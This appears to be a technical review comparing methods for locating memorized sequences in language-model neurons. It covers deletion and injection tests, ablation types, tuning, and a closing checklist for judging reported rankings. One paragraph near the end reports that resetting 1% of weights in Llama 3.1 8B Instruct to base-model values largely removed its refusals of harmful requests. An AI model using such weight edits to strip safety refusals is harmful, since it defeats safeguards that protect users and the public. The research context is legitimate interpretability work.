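Chang and colleagues report the same ranking of methods for both tests, with Activations last. But in the injection test with 0.1% of neurons injected, Activations beats Integrated Gradients on both Pythia models. At an equal budget, it leads by 4.7 points on the larger model and 3.6 on the smaller. Both gaps are three to four times the standard error of the difference, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

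Integrated Gradients does better than Activations in the deletion test. Removing the 0.1% of neurons that it selects lowers suffix accuracy on the target sequence by 16.9 points in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 11.5 for Activations. In Pythia-2.8B the drop is 16.7 points compared with 13.0, and accuracy on the other memorized sequences falls by 0.9 points compared with 3.1. Activations is therefore better at finding the neurons that the tester trained, but worse at finding neurons whose removal lowers accuracy on the target. In the same test, Zero-Out does better than Integrated Gradients on GPT2-XL but worse on Pythia-2.8B.

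### Three neurons

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations 1, 1 and 3, and all three output vectors have length 1. The probability of the correct token is

P = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

Either of the first two neurons is enough to make the model certain. Neuron 3 is very active but has no effect on this token. It might be active on almost any English text.

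- Activations gives the scores 1, 1 and 3.
- Zero-Out gives 0, 0 and 0, because P stays at 1 whichever single neuron is missing.
- Integrated Gradients scales the layer from zero to its real activations, so that P = min(1, 2α). Neurons 1 and 2 each have a gradient of 1 until α reaches 0.5, and a gradient of 0 after that. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.
- An L1 mask, as in Slimming, minimizes −log(min(1, m₁ + m₂)) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + m₃). If λ is below 1, the first two gates fall from 1 to 0.5 and stop, because closing them further would raise the loss faster than it lowered the penalty. The third gate falls to 0.
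- An L0 mask, which Hard Concrete approximates, pays λ for each open gate, however wide it is open. The cheapest solution keeps one of the first two neurons, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0.

The table shows what happens to P when a tester removes the neurons with the highest scores and breaks ties at random.

| Method | Scores | P without the top neuron | P without the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
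| Activations | 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero-Out | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 in one case out of three |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L1 mask | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L0 mask | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 in one case out of two |

At a budget of one neuron, every method fails, including those that scored the neurons sensibly. At a budget of two, Integrated Gradients and the L1 mask always succeed. Zero-Out succeeds only by chance, although its score is closest in design to the deletion test. Activations removes neuron 3 and one of the others, which erases nothing and harms every text that depends on neuron 3.

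Hard Concrete would probably do better than the L0 mask in the table. Its gates are random during training, so the favoured gate is sometimes closed. When it is closed, opening the spare neuron's gate lowers the loss, but opening neuron 3's gate doesn't. The spare neuron should therefore rank second.

The example can also reproduce the reversal between the two tests. Suppose the tester trained the output vectors of neurons 1 and 3, and neuron 3 ended up contributing nothing. With two picks, Activations would find 75% of the trained neurons on average and Integrated Gradients 50%. In the deletion test, removing the neurons picked by Integrated Gradients would erase the token, but removing those picked by Activations wouldn't. It is unknown whether Pythia's injected neurons behave like this, because Chang and colleagues did not measure which of them are needed to produce the sentence.

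### Single and joint effects

Zero-Out fails in the example because it removes one neuron while its substitute is still on. Testing pairs of neurons would solve this case, but Pythia-6.9B has 137 billion pairs, which would take more than 250 years to test at Zero-Out's speed. Larger groups would take even longer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the combined effect of several components need not equal the sum of their individual effects, so a complete causal account of n components would require 2ⁿ runs, one for every subset.

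Integrated Gradients has a different weakness. It gives the same scores to two neurons that can replace each other and to two neurons that are both needed. If both are needed, so that P = h₁h₂, then P is α² along the path and the scores are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Yet removing one neuron leaves P unchanged in the first case and reduces it to zero in the second. Zero-Out separates the two cases, and so do the masks, which keep both gates fully open when both neurons are needed. A high Integrated Gradients score combined with a Zero-Out score near zero is therefore a likely sign of redundancy.

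Chang and colleagues believe that the mask methods perform best because they learn to mask many neurons together, while the other methods consider each neuron individually. The version of Integrated Gradients they ran is a partial exception, because it scales a whole layer at a time and so finds the redundant pair in the example. The version that changes one neuron at a time would give 0, 0 and 0.

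Their explanation works better when the neurons are in different layers. Suppose neuron 2 is in a later layer and adds its 1 regardless of neuron 1. Integrated Gradients scales one layer at a time, so one of the two neurons is always fully on, P stays at 1, and both neurons score 0. Mask training adjusts the gates of all layers together, and they still settle at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If a memorized sequence is spread over many layers, as the deletion results suggest, this difference could explain the masks' advantage.

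When more neurons together store one sentence, each matters less by itself, so methods that look at neurons separately should lose the most accuracy. The injection scores for the small GPT-2 fit this explanation. With 37 neurons injected (0.1% of the total), Zero-Out finds 54.1% of them, Integrated Gradients 53.5%, and Hard Concrete 56.4%, when each method selects as many neurons as were injected. With 369 neurons injected, Zero-Out drops to 24.9% and Integrated Gradients to 20.5%, while Hard Concrete drops only to 49.5%.

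Joint training is still not an established cause of the gap. Unlike Integrated Gradients, the masks also use the loss instead of the probability, act on every position of the text and have several tuned settings. Joint training can't explain why Hard Concrete beats Slimming by more than 10 points on Pythia at the larger budget, since both train their gates jointly. A cleaner experiment would be to run Integrated Gradients with all layers scaled together, or train a mask on one layer at a time, and measure how much of the gap remains.

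### Sufficient and necessary sets

A set of neurons is sufficient if the model still reproduces the sequence with all other neurons turned off. It is necessary if the model stops reproducing the sequence when the set is turned off. In the example, neurons 1 and 2 are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. The smallest necessary set contains both.

A set is necessary exactly when the neurons outside it are not sufficient. So if switching on extra neurons never does harm, a necessary set must include at least one neuron from every sufficient set.

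When a model stores a sequence redundantly, the smallest sufficient set of neurons and the smallest necessary set can be very different in size. Suppose a model has five separate routes to the same suffix, and each route needs all 20 of its neurons. The smallest sufficient set is one route, or 20 neurons. The smallest necessary set is five neurons, one from each route. Neither set includes all 100 neurons that store the suffix. A mask with a strong penalty would find one route, and removing that route would leave the other four working.

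Slimming and Hard Concrete do well in the deletion test even though they train for sufficiency, which suggests that Pythia doesn't keep many complete spare copies of a memorized sequence. Removing Hard Concrete's top 0.5% in Pythia-6.9B lowers suffix accuracy to about the level of unmemorized text, which would be unlikely if a complete spare copy survived. The evidence isn't decisive, because some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

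The neuron budget also doesn't depend on the mask's size. If a trained mask leaves 5% of the gates open, the top 0.5% is a tenth of a set sufficient to reproduce the sequence. The ranking of the open gates determines which tenth the tester removes, but training barely constrains that ranking because it only has to keep the whole set working. A tester can learn more by also running the model with only the named neurons on and reporting the smallest budget at which it still reproduces the sequence.

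### Ranking within layers or across the model

Chang and colleagues repeated the injection test with one ranking for the entire model instead of one per layer. Each cell in the table gives percent recall with 0.1% of neurons injected, first for the per-layer rankings and then for the single ranking.

| Method | GPT2-XL, budget 0.1% | GPT2-XL, budget 0.5% | Pythia-6.9B, budget 0.1% | Pythia-6.9B, budget 0.5% |
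|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5 / 49.8 | 68.0 / 63.6 | 46.4 / 28.7 | 82.3 / 55.8 |
| Slimming | 35.4 / 18.1 | 69.5 / 54.0 | 48.5 / 39.1 | 71.0 / 64.3 |
| Zero-Out | 14.3 / 14.7 | 31.9 / 31.1 | not run | not run |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.8 / 2.5 | 29.7 / 6.0 | 29.3 / 19.7 | 39.6 / 28.9 |
| Activations | 7.5 / 3.5 | 30.6 / 6.7 | 34.0 / 21.2 | 59.5 / 50.2 |

The paper describes the two sets of results as consistent, and the mask methods do stay ahead of the others. But on Pythia-6.9B at the larger budget, which of the two mask methods does better depends on the ranking. Hard Concrete leads Slimming by 11 points with a separate ranking for each layer and trails it by 8.5 points with a single ranking.

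Most methods lose recall because a single ranking fills up with neurons from the bottom layers. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the scores in each layer add up to the fall in probability when that layer is removed. If removing one layer lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.02, its neurons' scores add up to 0.95, while those in a layer whose removal lowers it by 0.05 add up to only 0.05. Neurons in the first of these layers therefore tend to rank higher, whether or not they have anything to do with the sequence. Zero-Out's recall barely changes on GPT2-XL, which suggests that the effect of removing a single neuron is easier to compare across layers.

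Ranking neurons within each layer corrects this, but it also gives the method some information about the answer, because the injection test spreads the trained neurons roughly evenly over the layers.

Other scores mostly select neurons at the opposite end of the network. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) first chooses feed-forward layers by how strongly their output points towards the target token, then chooses neurons that contribute heavily to the running state at those layers. In OLMo-7B, 84–91% of the resulting edits fall in the last eight of 32 layers.

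Favouring low layers and favouring top layers may both be reasonable. A change in a low layer passes through every later computation, so a score that measures total effect on the output tends to favour low layers. The top layers write most directly to the prediction, so a score that measures direct contribution favours them. Two methods can therefore select different layers even if each measures its own quantity correctly. One compromise is to rescale the scores within each layer before ranking across the whole model, for instance by how far they exceed that layer's average for unrelated texts.

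### Memorization in the attention layers

All five methods rank only feed-forward neurons. If memorization also depends on attention, the methods can only look for the best feed-forward substitute for a mechanism that is partly elsewhere. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined both feed-forward and attention components in GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They counted a paragraph as memorized if the model, given a 50-token prefix, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Of 13,450 paragraphs, 442 met this standard.

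They then computed the gradient of an objective that raises the loss on a memorized paragraph and penalizes changes to the model's predictions on other paragraphs. For each component, they took the largest gradient of any weight in it. This value stood out for the matrix that determines what attention head 2 in layer 1 copies from earlier positions.

This head attends mostly to rare words. Across the corpus, its attention to a token has a correlation of −0.97 with the token's frequency rank. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. Their test of the prefix fits this idea. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, with a random token shortened the correctly reproduced continuation by 45 tokens.

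As a further check, they fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for ten steps. This made the model forget the memorized paragraphs more thoroughly than fine-tuning all the weights did, and changed its output on other paragraphs less. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. The random control makes this better evidence than a successful edit alone, but they used the same objective to choose the weights and to train them. The chosen weights are the ones where training on that objective changes the model fastest, and these are not necessarily the weights that store the paragraphs.

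Methods also disagree within the study by Stoehr and colleagues. They write in their limitations that different methods point to similar components, but note elsewhere that activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of the model into another, points to different ones. This may be because their patching experiment measures which states carry the effect of one changed prefix token to the first wrong token, while the weight gradients cover the whole continuation. Also, the rare-word head may matter mainly for texts the model can guess, as Dentan and colleagues suspect.

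Eichin and colleagues also found that most of the individual weights they removed were in attention layers. The injection test can't reveal whether the five methods miss memorized content there, because the tester trains only feed-forward vectors, which is where the methods assume the content is stored. In the deletion test, this blind spot may appear as forgetting that is incomplete or needs a large budget. Ranking heads and neurons in one list would test for it, provided they are compared at equal forgetting. The comparison needs that condition because one head carries far more of the model's computation than one neuron.

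### What replaces a removed neuron

Chang and colleagues list mean ablation among the alternatives to zero ablation that they did not try. Mean ablation sets a neuron to its average activation on ordinary text. In the three-neuron example, if neuron 3 has an average of 3, mean ablation leaves it unchanged and avoids the damage that zeroing it does to other texts. If neurons 1 and 2 each have an average of 0.1, replacing both lowers P to 0.2. If their averages are 0.6, P stays at 1, so the model still produces the token, even though zeroing both neurons would remove it.

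Zero ablation measures everything a neuron contributes, while mean ablation measures what it does on this sequence beyond its usual activity. Mean ablation is therefore more relevant to the claim that a neuron is specific to one sequence. A method like Activations, which favours neurons that are always highly active, might look less destructive under mean ablation but also appear to cause less forgetting.

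Hakimi and colleagues object to zeroing because a neuron can take part in several unrelated features, and setting it to zero removes its contribution to all of them. They instead edit the output vector v_i and leave the activation unchanged. They aim for a new value of the vector's projection onto one token while keeping its projections onto all other tokens as close as possible to their original values. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the method needs no gradients.

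They tested the method on 634 prefix-continuation pairs from OLMo-7B. A continuation counts as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, produced by several decoding strategies, closely matches the original 20 tokens. After they edited at most five vectors per continuation, 24.5% of the continuations were still recoverable, compared with 71.9% when they zeroed the same vectors instead.

This is weaker evidence against zeroing than it seems, because the edit does more than remove a contribution. It asks for the neuron's push towards the target token to become a push 20 times as strong in the opposite direction. The model can represent only a fraction c of the requested change, and c depends on the token. The edit therefore multiplies the original push by

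1 − 21c

The edit reaches a factor of 0, which is equivalent to zeroing, at c = 0.048. At c = 0.2 the factor is −3.2, so the neuron suppresses the token more than three times as strongly as it originally promoted it. In a simpler version that edits at one position, all 28 continuations with a typical c below 0.05 stayed recoverable, compared with 43.4% of the 256 with a typical c of at least 0.2.

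Much of the gap between 71.9% and 24.5% could therefore come from making neurons suppress the target token. This is useful for stopping the model from reciting a sequence, but it is weak evidence of where the sequence is stored, since a neuron can suppress a token it never helped to produce. Zero ablation can't make a neuron suppress a token this way, so it is better suited to testing localization. The zeroing result also involves at most five of 352,256 neurons, far fewer than Chang and colleagues removed, so it doesn't show that zeroing the usual number of neurons fails.

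The edits also have side effects. They damaged 19.3% of the model's correct predictions in other contexts that call for the same tokens, compared with 4.1% for REVS, an earlier method that also edits output vectors. Perplexity on Wikipedia text started at 16.6 and rose by an average of 53 after 100 edits to the same model. The average covers three editing orders, for which the rise ranged from 1.5 to 108. On the three other models that Hakimi and colleagues tried, REVS left fewer continuations recoverable than these edits did.

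### Tuning on five sequences

The standard errors in Chang and colleagues' injection results show that the five sequences they used for tuning are too few to choose settings reliably. For Hard Concrete on Pythia-6.9B, with 0.1% injected and an equal budget, the standard error over 156 sentences is 0.60 points, so the scores of individual sentences have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. An average over five of them would have a standard error of 3.4 points. Slimming beats Hard Concrete by 2.1 points under the same conditions, and a luckier choice of settings could easily reverse that gap.

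In the example, training the mask for too short a time would make the method look worse than it is. All three gates start at 1, and while m₁ + m₂ is above 1, the loss is flat and only the penalty acts, so the gates fall at the same speed. If training stops when they reach 0.6, they all have the same score, and neuron 3 is as likely to be named as the two that matter. The third gate falls below the other two only after they stop at 0.5.

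The results also depend on the criterion for choosing the settings, and Chang and colleagues write only that they used performance on the five sequences. Tuning to maximize forgetting will tend to favour a large λ or long training if these make the ranking more destructive, while tuning to minimize harm to other text will favour a smaller λ or shorter training. Two careful teams could therefore tune the same method for different goals and rank it differently against the others. The other three methods have almost nothing to tune, so their results depend much less on these choices.

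### Masks outside memorization

If the mask methods are better at localization in general, they should also do better on other behaviours. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests this on 12 combinations of task and model, with tasks that include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each method ranks a model's components for a task. The benchmark leaves the top k components unchanged, replaces all others with their values from a different input, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. This tests whether the top components are sufficient for the behaviour, which matches the masks' objective better than the deletion test does.

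Matryoshka attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, leads the benchmark's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It gives each component i a score S_i. At every training step it draws a random budget k and sets the gates to

m_i = sigmoid(S_i + c), with c chosen so that all gates add up to k

It then adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour. It has no sparsity penalty, so there is no λ to tune. The same scores have to work at every budget, so the result is a ranking, whereas an ordinary mask is fitted to one size. In the three-neuron example, it would rank the first two neurons equally and the third last.

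Older masks did less well. Arora and colleagues tested two, one of which, Node Pruning, uses the same random gates as Hard Concrete. Both were trained at one fixed level of sparsity and scored highly on the benchmark's main measure, but that measure averages over budgets from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and the large budgets dominate it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because keeping nearly all the components preserves the behaviour regardless of how they are ranked.

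Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, compactness, which gives more weight to small budgets. Both older masks did worse on compactness than a simple method that multiplies each activation's change by its gradient. Training many masks at different sparsities helped, but it took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution and still didn't match it. Matryoshka attribution beats Integrated Gradients on compactness only for some kinds of component, unless it draws small budgets more often during training.

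Budgets of 0.1% or 0.5% are at the small end, so these results give no general reason to expect a mask to do best there. The evidence for Hard Concrete's advantage on memorized sequences has to come from the memorization tests. Arora and colleagues also found that the gradient methods that did poorly on the benchmark disagreed with theirs mostly about feed-forward blocks and hardly at all about attention heads. Chang and colleagues compare their five methods only on the feed-forward part, where disagreement is apparently greatest.

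One of their experiments is closer to a deletion test. They looked for the weights that make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse harmful requests, and reset the chosen 1% to their values in the base model, the version before instruction training. A score for compliance with such requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on an instruction-following test fell only from 74.7% to 71.7%. With the same number of weights chosen by Expected Gradients, a randomized form of Integrated Gradients, the compliance score reached 59.5 and instruction-following accuracy fell to 47.5%.

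At an equal budget, the mask removed more of the target behaviour and did less harm, which Hard Concrete does not achieve on memorized sequences. The difference may come from the replacement values, because the base model's weights, unlike zeros, already worked together before the change. Refusal also spans many prompts, which gives the mask far more training data than a single 48-token suffix.

Matryoshka attribution also offers a way to test why masks perform better. Before training, all scores are equal, so a budget of k opens every gate to the same fraction, and drawing k at random scales all components together from off to on. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the scores equal, on average, those of Integrated Gradients minus a constant. A tester could stop training after one step, ten steps or thousands, and measure forgetting and collateral damage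 each time. Because the objective and components stay the same, any gain over the first step would come from the additional training.

### Checks for a reported ranking

Few of these problems are specific to memorization. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, re-examined four claims about internal representations in 17 models and found that several depended on the choice of measurement. In one case, ranking language-selective neurons a different way reversed the direction of the difference between languages. The following checks apply to most published comparisons of localization methods.

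1. Find out whether the test kept the named neurons or removed them. A method that trains a mask to preserve behaviour starts with an advantage when the test keeps them.
2. Look at damage at equal forgetting, since a ranking at equal budgets can reward the most destructive method.
3. Check whether the researchers ranked neurons within layers or across the model, and whether the order of the methods survives the other choice. If they report only one, the order of close competitors is uncertain.
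4. List the components that the method could choose from. If the list leaves out attention or the lowest layer, the result is the best location among those allowed.
5. Compare the result with random neurons from the same layers, treated in the same way. Hakimi and colleagues did this and found that the same edit on random neurons left at least 99.8% of continuations recoverable, so their choice of neurons clearly mattered.
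6. Ask what replaced the removed activity. Results from zeroing, averaging and editing don't belong in one ranking, and neither do interventions of different strength. Wu and colleagues found that a fixed raw strength changed the internal state by 12% in one model and 27% in another, which contributed to an apparent trend with model size.
7. See how the researchers tuned each method and whether they scored it on different texts. In one model that Wu and colleagues examined, single neurons separated a concept from other text by about six standard deviations on the data used to select them, and by about two on new data.
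8. Check how the study measured forgetting. When Hakimi and colleagues let OLMo-7B always pick the most probable token, REVS left 12.6% of continuations reproducible and their own method 14.5%. With all 21 outputs the figures were 32.0% and 24.5%, so the order of the two methods reversed.
9. Compare the gap between methods with its standard error, and look for the same order on more than one model. If the order changes with the model, the reader should treat the methods as tied.
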